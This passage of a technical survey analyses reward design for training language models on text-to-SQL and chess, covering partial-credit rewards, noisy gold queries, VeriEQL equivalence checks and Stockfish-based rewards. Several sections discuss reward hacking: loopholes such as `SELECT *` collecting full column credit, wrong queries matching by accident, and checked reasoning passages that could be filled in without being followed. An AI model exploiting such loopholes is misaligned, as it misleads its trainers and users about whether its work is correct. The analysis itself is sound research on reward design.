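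Ordinary programs compute five of the terms, but the judge is a learned model and carries the usual risk of reward hacking. The schema and bigram terms are not learned, but they measure similarity to one correct query, so a different correct query loses points.

The developers say they chose the weights so that a wrong query can never score higher than a correct one. A correct query in the right format earns at least 5 points, 3 for execution and 1 each for syntax and format. A wrong query that nearly copies the gold query can earn close to 4 points from the syntax, schema, bigram and format terms. The judge can add up to 2 more, so the guarantee holds only if it gives such a query no more than about 1.

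The developers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO, on 8,026 BIRD questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also trained versions with only some of the rewards:

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy on BIRD's development set |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.7% |
| Execution | 62.3% |
| Execution and syntax | 62.8% |
| Execution, syntax and schema | 63.1% |
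| Execution, syntax, schema and bigrams | 63.8% |
| Judge only | 63.8% |
| All | 64.0% |

Because every version starts from the same model, this is a fairer test than a comparison between systems. Adding all the partial rewards to the execution reward raised accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 26 of the 1,534 questions. Adding the judge at the end gained only four questions, which could easily be chance. The bigram reward raised the queries' textual similarity to the gold queries by 3.9 points but raised their accuracy by less than one point.

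The case for reinforcement learning over imitation is stronger. Fine-tuning the same model on gold queries gave 61.5% accuracy on BIRD but lowered accuracy on Spider, which it had not trained on, from 77.9% to 68.1%. The model trained with all six rewards reached 78.7% on Spider.

The full system depends on another learned model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to remove tables and columns that look irrelevant before the policy sees a question. With this filtering, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 65.3% on BIRD's development set. The system's headline test score of 72.8% comes from a longer pipeline that also corrects queries and uses a second trained model to choose among candidates.

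### Think2SQL: partial credit for the result

Papicchio and colleagues compute partial credit from the result of the query and ignore its text. They combine three measures:

- **Cell precision** is the share of the returned values that appear in the gold result.
- **Cell recall** is the share of the gold result's values that the query returned.
- **Tuple cardinality** is the smaller number of rows divided by the larger.

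For the query missing the condition, these are 2/3, 1 and 2/3. For the query with `>`, they are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. A simple average would again be higher for the query missing the condition, at 0.78 compared with 0.67.

These measures can also give a wrong query a perfect score. As defined, they ignore which row each value is in. If a faulty join puts Ann in IT and Bob in Sales when Ann is in Sales and Bob is in IT, the result still has the right values and the right number of rows, so all three measures equal 1.

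The study compares three rewards on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on BIRD:

- The binary reward is 0.95 times execution match plus 0.05 for correct formatting.
- The graded reward replaces execution match with the combined measure.
- The gated reward gives 0 to a query that does not run, at least 0.1 to a correctly formatted one that does, and the combined measure itself once that exceeds 0.1.

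It also tests three ways of normalising the rewards during training: GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, normalisation across the whole training batch, and no division. The table gives percentage accuracy on BIRD's development set under the stricter comparison.

| Model size | Group (binary / graded / gated) | Batch (binary / graded / gated) | No division (binary / graded / gated) |
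|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.5 / 55.8 / 59.6 | 58.2 / 54.9 / 57.8 | 57.2 / 58.0 / 56.2 |
| 8 billion | 55.5 / 57.6 / 57.8 | 58.8 / 56.0 / 56.8 | 57.0 / 55.3 / 55.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.1 / 61.3 / 58.8 | 61.4 / 61.5 / 61.0 | 60.9 / 59.4 / 59.9 |

The gated reward beats the binary one by 5.1 points for the smallest model under group normalisation, but the binary reward is slightly ahead under batch normalisation. With the best normalisation for each reward, the gated reward leads by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and the binary reward leads by 1.0 at 8 billion. At 14 billion, the best binary and graded results are nearly equal. Papicchio and colleagues used the binary reward for their final 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

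Their explanation is that a small model often fails every attempt at a question, so partial credit gives it something to learn from. A larger model succeeds often enough without partial credit, and may learn to collect it for its own sake. The gated reward's poor result at 14 billion parameters under group normalisation fits this explanation, but the study does not show what the model did to earn the reward.

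In the same study, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.3% when trained with the Arctic reward and group normalisation, compared with 54.5% for the binary reward and 59.6% for the gated reward. This is the best-controlled comparison between the Arctic reward and partial credit, because the model, data and training method were the same. But each configuration used a single random seed for training, and the study's error margins come from repeated testing of the finished models. Differences of a point or two may therefore not recur in a second training run.

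### PaVeRL-SQL: credit for each correct column

*PaVeRL-SQL* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that gives partial credit for whole columns. The reward is the fraction of the gold result's columns that the query reproduced, multiplied by 10. A query that runs but is incorrect gets 0.5, and one that fails to run gets 0. As printed, the first two cases overlap, because a query that reproduces only some of the columns is also incorrect, but the 0.5 presumably goes to queries with no correct column.

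A query that returns only the names when the question asks for names and spending therefore earns 5. The query that returns departments A, B and C earns just 0.5, because its single column does not match the gold column. This closes the loophole of forgetting the condition but opens another, because extra columns do not lower the reward. A policy can write `SELECT *`, which returns every column of the table, and get the full reward whenever it picks the right rows. Hao and colleagues argue that users often accept extra columns, but they might not if the database holds salaries or medical records.

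The starting model was again OmniSQL with 7 billion parameters. Training on BIRD raised its accuracy from 63.9% to 67.2% by the official test, which rejects extra columns, so the trained model can't have relied heavily on `SELECT *`. On the SQLite part of Spider 2.0, a much harder benchmark, a version trained on synthetic questions scored 17.0% against OmniSQL's 15.6%, a difference of two questions out of 135.

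The largest gain came on a private set of MySQL questions, where accuracy rose from 20.1% to 74.7%. Answers could include up to four extra columns and still count as correct, and the training data included 2,000 of the company's own examples, so the gain is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

Hao and colleagues did not report a version trained with an all-or-nothing reward, but they found that mixing positive and negative rewards made training unstable. The spacing between the reward values may have been the cause. The sign alone cannot explain the instability under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to all the rewards.

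### Whether the comparisons are fair

| System | Starting model | BIRD development set | Tested against an execution-only reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | OmniSQL, 7, 14 and 32 billion | 68.9%, 70.1%, 70.5% | No figures |
| Reasoning-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3, 7 and 14 billion | 58.7%, 64.0%, 65.3% | Yes, at 7 billion: 1.7 points better |
| Think2SQL | Qwen3, 4, 8 and 14 billion | 59.6%, 58.8%, 61.3% (stricter test) | Yes: result depends on size and normalisation |
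| PaVeRL-SQL | OmniSQL, 7 billion | 67.2% | No |

Comparing these scores cannot settle the dispute, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Even systems trained with nearly the same reward get widely different scores. Gajjar and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct execution and formatting, and it reached 60.0% on BIRD's development set. The execution-only version of Reasoning-SQL scored 62.3% at the same size. Training on BIRD alone with Arctic's reward gave 63.9% when it started from Qwen2.5-Coder and 67.6% when it started from OmniSQL. This range of almost eight points is larger than any difference between rewards in the controlled tests.

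Yao and colleagues tried to make a fair comparison with Reasoning-SQL by retraining the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on BIRD alone. They reported 66.5% for their reward against 64.2% for Reasoning-SQL. But 64.2% is the score of a model that Pourreza and colleagues had only prompted with example reasoning, not trained. Their trained model scored 65.3%, which cuts the gap from 2.3 points to 1.2.

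On Spider, training with the simple reward raised the model's score by 0.6 points, from 86.6% to 87.2%, while training with the composite reward raised it by 2.0 points, from 79.4% to 81.4%. The simple reward's higher final score therefore reflects the higher score the untrained model already had in that team's set-up. On BIRD, the simple reward added more, 5.0 points against 2.2, though Reasoning-SQL may have had less room to improve because Gemini helped with the schema.

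PaVeRL-SQL and the BIRD-only version of Arctic are easier to compare because both started from the same OmniSQL model. They scored 67.2% and 67.6% respectively, and 69.3% and 69.4% with voting among several answers. Their training details still differ, but these scores provide no evidence that credit for partly correct columns helped.

The controlled tests suggest that partial credit can help small models, especially with GRPO's usual normalisation, but that the benefit shrinks or disappears as models grow. With or without partial credit, the reward can be wrong if the gold query is wrong or an incorrect query matches by accident.

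More recent work has moved partial credit to the steps before the final query. Dave and colleagues describe two systems from 2026 that let the model explore a database over several turns. SQL-Trail adds rewards for useful intermediate steps and for avoiding unnecessary turns. Without the step rewards, the model learned more slowly and was less accurate at the end of training.

TRUST-SQL starts without the database schema and has to find the relevant tables itself. It uses one reward for the choice of tables and columns and another for the query, and each reward updates only the tokens that produced the part it scores. This way, a mistake in the final query does not penalize a successful search for the tables. With the same model and data, this improved accuracy by a relative 9.9% over standard GRPO.

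### The cost of running every query

Training with execution match requires running many queries. Each model in *Think2SQL* went through about 565 updates with 256 outputs each, or roughly 145,000 queries. Training took 15 hours for the smallest model and 25 for the largest on eight high-end H100 processors, while supervised fine-tuning took one hour on four. Papicchio and colleagues attribute most of the computation to calculating rewards.

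Some queries are far slower than others. If a query doesn't specify how two tables of 100,000 rows each relate, the database may try to form all ten billion combinations. A time limit stops such queries, and Arctic's developers also saved time by removing slow gold queries. Hao and colleagues ran each gold query once before training and stored its result. Papicchio and colleagues suggest storing the results of the policy's queries too, since the policy often repeats them.

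Another option is to calculate the reward without running the queries, which also helps when privacy rules restrict access to the data. Graph-Reward-SQL does this by representing queries as graphs. Gajjar and colleagues describe it as using fewer resources than execution, with no loss in the quality of the model's reasoning.

Tree similarity of editing distance, which Dave and colleagues describe among the field's evaluation measures, is a simpler measure of structure. It parses both queries into syntax trees, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, divides this count by the size of the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. The score correlates strongly with execution accuracy, but it can still rank a wrong query above a correct one, a problem that more complex structural methods have to overcome. In the departments example, the wrong condition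 `spend > 1500000` is one substitution away from the gold query, while the correct `NOT spend < 1500000` needs two edits.

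## When the SQL answer key or the test database misleads

An execution reward is right only if the gold query answers the question and the database contains rows that would expose a mistake. Both conditions often fail in BIRD. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) measures both problems and introduces ReViSQL, a text-to-SQL training method that changes the training data and the reward to reduce them.

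### Auditing the answer key

The team drew about 2,500 items at random from BIRD's training set. Besides the question and gold query, many items have "external knowledge", short notes that define a term or give a formula. Every item went through five stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model looked for errors and could run up to 30 queries on the database.
2. A SQL expert examined the item with a checklist, then read the model's report and drafted any correction.
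3. A second expert examined the item again and checked the draft.
4. If the experts still disagreed, three of them met to settle the matter.
5. A program confirmed that the corrected query returned something, and that its result differed from the original query's.

| Problem found | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Wrong gold query | 52.1% |
| Flawed question | 26.2% |
| Wrong external knowledge | 18.2% |
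| Question the database cannot answer (item dropped) | 1.5% |
| At least one problem | 61.1% |

The language model could not have done this alone, because it found only 24.5% of the errors. When it did flag an error, it was right 90.6% of the time. The experts made mistakes too, and 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed the second expert's check.

Some of the gold queries were plainly wrong. For a question about how many male users posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, the gold query counted tweets instead of users and required only more than 10 likes. Other corrections depend on how strictly one reads the question. For example, one original query returned a single film even if several tied for the most ratings, while the corrected query returns all of them. The 52.1% is therefore the share of queries the experts thought needed changing, and some of those changes are debatable.

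### What a wrong gold query teaches

A wrong gold query does harm mainly when the policy tends to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the query, because training then rewards the mistake. If none of the policy's attempts match the wrong query, it does little harm, since GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

Suppose the gold query should count users but omits `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates, so it counts a user once for every popular tweet. If two of eight attempts also omit it and the other six are correct, the wrong queries each get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones each get −0.58. The same omission recurs in BIRD, so training can reinforce it on many questions. Zhu and Choi found that a model trained on the uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

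The researchers measured the overall effect on Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, using Arcwise-Plat, a set of 498 questions from BIRD's development set. The company Arcwise corrected the set first, and then the researchers' own group did. One version corrects only the gold queries, and the other also corrects the questions and the external knowledge. The table shows accuracy with one answer per question. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

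| Training | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 81% | about 85% |
| Original BIRD data, changed reward | about 74% | about 80% |
| Corrected data, ordinary execution reward | 88.55% | about 90% |
| Corrected data, changed reward | 91.37% | 93.8% |

Training on the original data made the model worse, even though that set has 3.8 times as many items as the corrected one.

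A second comparison kept the ordinary execution reward and changed only the training data. When trained on the corrected data, Qwen3-235B scored 16.1 points higher on the first version of the test (87.3% against about 71%) and 11.0 points higher on the second. It also gained 11.8 points on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0 and 14.0 points on the Snowflake part.

The same research group corrected both the training data and the final test, so some of the gain on Arcwise-Plat could come from learning the group's conventions about ties and duplicates. The gains on Spider 2.0, where other people wrote the gold queries, suggest this isn't the whole explanation.

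### The noisy-label study

A smaller experiment by the same group avoids part of this problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found and corrected errors in 372 (62%) of 600 BIRD training items. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original items than when trained on the corrected ones. Both sets had the same number of items, and the test used only Arcwise's corrections, which came from outside the group.

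Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm that adjusts the training update for a known rate of reward errors. Models trained with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data, and one did worse than it did with plain GRPO. The algorithm is designed for random errors, but a wrong gold query gives the same wrong verdict every time its question comes up.

Zhu and Kang were mainly responding to claims that wrong labels hardly matter. An earlier experiment had trained a model on maths answers that were supposedly all wrong, and it came within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those answers and found eight were right. They removed the correct answers they could find, 16.4% of the set, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 test than when trained on correct answers, and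 did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The wrong labels in this experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why their result differs from studies in which models tolerated many reward errors. Those studies flipped rewards at random instead of rewarding mistakes the model already tended to make. People made the errors in BIRD, but models also make some of the same mistakes, such as leaving out `DISTINCT`.

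### Errors in the test sets

Benchmarks for comparing systems have similar faults. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found problems in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, the uncorrected version of Arcwise-Plat, and in 62.8% of the 121 Snowflake items in Spider 2.0 that have public gold queries. They counted ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, so not every problem would change a score. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its gold query uses a column that also includes kindergarten.

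When 16 systems were rescored on 100 corrected questions from BIRD's development set, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With a sample of 100, chance can reorder systems that are a question or two apart, but it cannot easily explain a gain of 19 questions.

SQL reward designs often score within a point or two of each other on BIRD's uncorrected development set. With this many faulty items, a gap that small could arise because one system matches BIRD's mistakes more often.

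### The right result from the wrong query

A correct gold query can still reward a wrong one. Zhu and Choi give the example of a question about how much a customer spends on book orders on average. Without the customer's name and the joins between tables, the two queries amount to this:

```sql
-- Gold query: the average of the order totals
SELECT AVG(total) FROM
  (SELECT SUM(price) AS total FROM items GROUP BY order_id);

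-- Policy's query: the average of the item prices
SELECT AVG(price) FROM items;
```

Suppose the customer placed one order, with items priced at 10 and 20. The order total is 30, so the gold query returns 30. The mean item price is 15, so the policy's query returns 15 and gets no reward.

Now suppose the customer bought the same items in two separate orders. The order totals are 10 and 20, so both queries return 15. Each query divides the same sum, one by the number of orders and the other by the number of items, so they agree only when every order has one item or the sum is zero. In BIRD's database, this customer's orders each have one item, so the wrong query earned full reward.

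*DualSQL* (2026) replaces BIRD's test with a stricter comparison of results that catches duplicated rows and rows in the wrong order. A stricter comparison would not help here, though, because both book-order queries return the same single number.

To measure how common such matches are, Zhu and Choi ran a pilot of 300 training steps on Kimi-K2.6 and applied a second checker, VeriEQL, to queries that had earned the reward. VeriEQL found that 32.8% of them were not equivalent to the gold query. The share varied between 28.8% and 38.4% and did not fall as the model improved.

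An execution reward does little to reduce errors that seldom change the result. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Blindness* that if queries with a certain error earn the same average reward as queries without it, training does not systematically reduce the error. They also simulated GRPO on a policy that wrongly joined tables in 20% of its queries. The error rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps when the errors never changed the result, but it fell to 5.4% within 500 steps when 30% of them did. A database that exposes a mistake only sometimes can therefore still teach the policy to avoid it, but more slowly. The simulated policy consisted of two adjustable error rates, so the speeds may not apply to a language model.

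### How VeriEQL searches for a difference

He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, describe a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. Such a database is a counterexample to the claim that the queries are equivalent. The search has four steps:

1. VeriEQL sets up the tables with a maximum number of rows. Every value is an unknown, and any row may be absent.
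2. It adds the database's own rules, such as the rule that no two customers share an ID.
3. It writes each query's result as a formula in the unknown values.
4. It passes everything to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and adds the condition that the two results differ.

Suppose the `items` table in the book orders example can have up to two rows, with prices p and q. If both items belong to one order, the gold query returns p + q and the policy's query returns (p + q)/2. These results differ whenever the total is not zero, so the solver can return prices such as 10 and 20 as a counterexample. With a limit of one row, no order can have two items, and VeriEQL would find no difference.

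If the solver proves that no such values exist, the queries agree on every database within the limit, but they may disagree on a larger one. ReViSQL allows two rows per table, so its search would miss the difference between a query for customers with more than five orders (`HAVING COUNT(*) > 5`) and one for customers with at least five (`>= 5`). With only two orders in the table, both return nothing. A higher limit would catch this case but miss the same difference at larger numbers, and no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always agree.

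In practice, small databases expose many of the differences. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied an extended version of VeriEQL to answers that had passed BIRD's official test. For the best of the ten systems studied, raising the row limit from one to two revealed many more differences, but raising it beyond three added few.

The original VeriEQL could handle about 85% of the query pairs in that study, and the extended version, which adds date and text functions, about 95%. When VeriEQL cannot handle a query or takes more than 30 seconds, ReViSQL gives the query full reward.

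### Which of the two queries is wrong

A counterexample proves that two queries differ, but not which one answers the question. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the best system's answers that had passed BIRD's test but that the search then refuted. The system's query was at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%, which leaves about 64% in which the gold query was wrong. On another 36 questions, the search refuted the answers of all ten systems. The gold query was at fault in 31 of these, the question in three, and the systems' answers in two.

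One faulty gold query searches for patients with an abnormal test result. Its condition, `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, excludes only the first of the two normal values it lists, because SQLite treats the text after `OR` as false.

ReViSQL's corrected gold queries should make such cases rarer, but duplicate rows may also cause misleading refutations. ReViSQL's execution test for most questions ignores repeated rows, whereas VeriEQL counts them by default, so a query that lists a customer twice can pass the first check and fail the second. Klopfenstein and colleagues changed VeriEQL to ignore repeats, as BIRD does, and their figures imply that it refuted between 14% and 19% of each system's accepted answers. That is about half the rate in ReViSQL's pilot, although the models and questions also differed. When Klopfenstein and colleagues ran the counterexamples on a real database, about 5% turned out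 to be false.

Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a company post about ReViSQL, reports that nearly a third of the rewarded queries returned different results from the gold query on some small database. The post says the reward "reinforced the wrong query" in these cases, which overstates the evidence because an unknown share of those queries were acceptable answers. However, the search for differences misses any that appear only in larger databases or in queries it cannot handle.

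### What the 0.2 penalty does

ReViSQL gives a query a reward of 1 if it passes the execution test and VeriEQL does not refute it, 0.8 if it passes the test but VeriEQL refutes it, and 0 if it fails the test. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. ReViSQL trains with CISPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how clipping limits updates but calculates advantages the same way, here in groups of 16.

What the penalty does therefore depends on the other attempts. Groups of four are enough to see this:

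| Rewards in the group | Advantages | Effect on the refuted queries (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | +1.21, +0.77, −0.99, −0.99 | Reinforced |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | Reinforced, with no trace of the penalty |
| 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | Discouraged |

In the first group, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.456, so the refuted query scores (0.8 − 0.45)/0.456 = +0.77. Without the penalty, it would have scored +1.

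Training reinforces a refuted query if its reward of 0.8 is above the group's mean. Refuted attempts pull the mean towards 0.8 but cannot move it past 0.8, so the result depends only on a, the number of attempts that earn 1, and c, the number that earn 0. The condition is 0.8c > 0.2a, or c > a/4. Training therefore discourages refuted queries only when fully accepted attempts outnumber failures by more than four to one.

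The penalty mainly affects questions the policy already answers correctly on most attempts. On a hard question, where most attempts fail, an accidental match still gets a strong positive signal. If no attempt is equivalent to the gold query, the penalty disappears.

Zhu and Choi kept the penalty small to limit the damage when VeriEQL is unreliable. But in a group with no failures, the size of the penalty doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, just as a larger penalty would. A correct query that VeriEQL refutes because the gold query is faulty would therefore be discouraged as strongly as it would be under a larger penalty.

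Giving refuted queries a reward of 0 would discourage them whenever at least one attempt passed both checks. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for instance, the refuted query would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two failures. But VeriEQL's mistakes would then also do harm on hard questions.

### "Sodium-free" and the reward for using the notes

The second change to the reward concerns the external knowledge. One BIRD question asks what percentage of an organisation's recipes are sodium-free, and a note defines this as `sodium = 0`, but the trained model wrote `sodium < 5`.

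Zhu and Choi present the model's query in this example as a failed answer, but Thinking Machines states that the two conditions return the same result. Which account is right depends on the recipes. If four recipes contain 0, 0, 3 and 40 units of sodium, the gold query returns 50% and the model's query returns 75%, so the execution reward is correctly 0. If no recipe has a value between 0 and 5, the results match and the wrong query earns the reward. VeriEQL could still show that the queries differ by constructing a single recipe with 3 units of sodium.

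Zhu and Choi read 33 failed answers from a model trained on execution results alone and attributed eight (24.2%) to ignored notes. They then required the model to write two extra passages. One turns each note into a requirement for the query and must appear by the model's second turn. The other checks the finished query against each note and must appear with the final answer. A program searches for these passages and deducts 0.1 for each missing one. If the model answers in its first turn, it loses 0.1 only if both are missing.

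This is a process reward, but the program checks only whether the passages are present. A model could copy the note, declare that the query satisfies it, and still write `sodium < 5`. After the change, only one of 23 failures in the pilot came from ignored notes, so the passages seem to have helped. However, the prompt also began to ask for them, which alone may explain some of the improvement.

Normalisation can also magnify this penalty. If all 16 attempts in a group are correct but one lacks a passage and earns 0.9, that attempt's advantage is −3.87, the same as if its query had been wrong.

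### Accuracy with a single answer

With both changes to the reward, Kimi-K2.6's accuracy rose from 88.55% to 91.37% on the test with corrected gold queries. The difference is 14 questions out of 498, so a repeated training run could give a noticeably larger or smaller gain. The better version also used the longer prompt, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the VeriEQL penalty, the process reward and the prompt. Correcting the data has a much larger effect, which appears in several models.

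The test uses BIRD's execution match, with one database per question. A query that matches by accident still counts as correct, so the higher score does not show whether the VeriEQL penalty made such matches rarer.

Zhu and Choi compare the model's score on corrected BIRD questions with the human score of 92.96%, which comes from BIRD's own test set. Thinking Machines says that general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s and cost more to run. The company sells Tinker, the service used to train ReViSQL, so it has a commercial interest in showing that custom training beats general models. The researchers have released their code and data, so others can check the results.

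Better gold queries cannot remove all the remaining errors. Zhu and Choi examined 64 wrong answers that the final model still gave when it voted among 16 attempts, and traced 44 of them to ambiguous questions. For a question about "Fresno schools", the gold query selects schools in Fresno County, while the model selected schools in the city of Fresno. Both readings are reasonable, but only the county reading earns the reward.

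## Chess engines as judges of a model's moves

A chess engine can score every legal move in any position, so it needs no answer key, unlike a check on SQL results. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) rates the engine it used at 2,894 on the Elo scale of playing strength, just above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882. Researchers have therefore used chess to test how much a language model that plays badly can learn from an accurate reward.

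### How Stockfish scores a move

Most of these studies use Stockfish, a free engine that combines a search with an evaluation. The search follows moves and replies to a set depth, counted in plies (moves by one side). At the end of each line, the evaluation gives the position a number in centipawns. The engine then works backwards from those numbers, assuming each side picks its best option.

Suppose White has two moves to choose from. After the first, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +20 and +30 centipawns to White. After the second, they lead to −200 and +50. Black would pick the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth +20 and the second −200. Once the search has found the −200 reply, it can skip the other, because the second move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, leaves time to search deeper.

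An engine's verdict on a move depends on how deep it searches. If giving up a knight forces checkmate nine plies later, a search that ends after eight may count only the lost knight. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe tests that gave Stockfish pairs of equivalent positions, such as a position and its copy with the colours swapped. At a depth of 10 plies, the two scores sometimes differed noticeably, while deeper searches were much more consistent. For training rewards, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, uses a depth of 12, and Liu and colleagues use 20.

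The evaluation is a learned model. Until 2020, Stockfish used a formula that experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network, trained on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so the network estimates in one step what a search would have found. Hu and colleagues note that Stockfish has had no hand-written formula since version 16.1. ChessArena is an exception among recent projects because it uses Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016 and has no network.

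A modern chess engine is therefore less like a compiler than it first appears, but its errors are harder to exploit than those of a reward model that reads free text. The policy can choose only among the legal moves, usually a few dozen, and the search corrects many of the network's mistakes. Even strong engines can make exploitable errors, though. Hu and colleagues mention programs trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, by leading it into serious blunders.

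### From centipawns to winning chances

Centipawns make an awkward reward because the same loss matters far more in some positions than in others. The chess site Lichess explains that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position, but makes almost no difference when the game is already won or lost. It converts an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

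For an advantage of one pawn, c is 100 and the exponential is e^(−0.368) = 0.692. The fraction is 2/1.692 = 1.182, so the winning chance is 50 + 50 × 0.182 = 59.1%. For c = 1000, the same steps give 97.5%. A drop from +100 to 0 therefore lowers a player's winning chance by 9.1 percentage points, while a drop from +1000 to +900 lowers it by only about 1.

Since version 15.1, Stockfish's +1 has stood for a likelihood of winning instead of the value of a pawn, according to the release notes. According to the Stockfish FAQ, +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. A question on the Lichess forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, points out that this is far from Lichess's curve, since nearly all the games that aren't won at +1.00 are draws. The two scales describe different players, as people often make mistakes in equal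 positions that strong engines usually draw.

The choice of scale affects the reward. On Stockfish's scale, dropping from +1.00 to 0.00 lowers the chance of winning by about 50 percentage points, but lowers the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, by only about 25. The scale can also change between engine versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update that refitted the displayed centipawns and winning chances without changing how the engine plays. Anyone training on these numbers has to keep the engine version fixed, as with Pylint's score.

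### One position under five rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a winning position. In two attempts it plays the best move, which keeps the evaluation at +1000. In four it plays a move that keeps +900, and in the other two it plays a move that lets the opponent equalise. The engine rates every other legal move worse than these three. The table gives the GRPO advantages under five rewards, the last of which uses the Lichess formula.

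| Reward | Keeps +1000 | Keeps +900 | Falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best move, 0 otherwise | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 for any of the three best moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank among legal moves, from 1 (best) to 0 (worst) | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| e^(−loss/120), with the loss in centipawns | +1.50 | −0.09 | −1.32 |
| Chance of winning | +0.61 | +0.56 | −1.73 |

The best-move reward is as low for the second move, which should still win, as for the third, which gives up the win. The top-three reward is the same for all three moves. A rank reward doesn't reflect that the gap between second and third place is much larger than the gap between first and second. The exponential reward used in *The Weight of Silence* is 0.43 for a loss of 100 centipawns, whether the game is level or already won.

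Only a reward based on the chance of winning reinforces both winning moves. But it gives the model little reason to finish the game, because a move that leads to a quick checkmate earns hardly more than one that keeps a large lead.

In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three of these options as rewards for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters: expected score, chance of winning, and rank among the legal moves. They tested the models on 10,000 puzzles. Expected score produced the best learning curve, possibly because it separates a move that saves a draw (about 0.5) from a move that loses (about 0). On Stockfish's scale, the chance of winning is close to zero for both.

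Training on rank also gave poor results in ChessArena. Liu and colleagues' model chose one of the engine's three best moves in 12.7% of positions after this training, down from about 23% before it. A player choosing at random did so in 14.8%. The developers suspect that learning the order of all the legal moves is unnecessary and distracts the model from finding the best few.

### Paying for format and legality

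A model that cannot reliably produce a legal move rarely gets as far as a good one. Liu and colleagues therefore add up three rewards, each worth 0 or 1 before weighting:

r = 0.1 · format + 0.3 · legal move + 0.6 · top-three move

They started from Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned it on chess conversations and other models' analyses, and then trained it with this reward on 56,000 positions. When they rewarded only top-three moves, training collapsed quickly. When they also rewarded legality but not format, the average reward fluctuated without clearly rising. Rewarding top-three moves, legality and format together led to steady improvement.

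The smaller reward terms matter most when no attempt finds a top move. They serve the same purpose as the 0.1 reward that Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 gives for a query that runs. The policy first learns to follow the rules, which makes a good move more likely later.

With the legal moves listed in the prompt, the share of top-three moves rose from 13.4% in the original model to 23.4% after fine-tuning and 40.2% after reinforcement learning. The last figure depends partly on how the test was built, because the developers used the finished model's own successes and failures to balance the difficulty of the 1,000 positions. In games against other models, the finished model was rated 1,776 and the fine-tuned version 1,612, but the finished model played only 16 games and the margins of error overlap.

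*The Weight of Silence* scores a move's quality only if the move is legal. An illegal or unreadable move receives −1 without the engine being run. A legal move receives between 0 and 1, depending on how many centipawns it loses. The developers first tried separate terms for legality and quality but rejected that design.

A reward can also ignore how good a move is. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) trains ten small models, each on one grandmaster's style, and then rewards them only for well-formed, legal moves, so the quality of play has to come from the earlier training.

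### Chess-R1 and its plateau

Chess-R1 is the best-known attempt to teach language models chess using an engine's evaluations. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They split the solutions of Lichess puzzles into single positions, which gave 19,200 training samples. Each prompt contained the position in FEN, a standard one-line notation, and a list of the legal moves.

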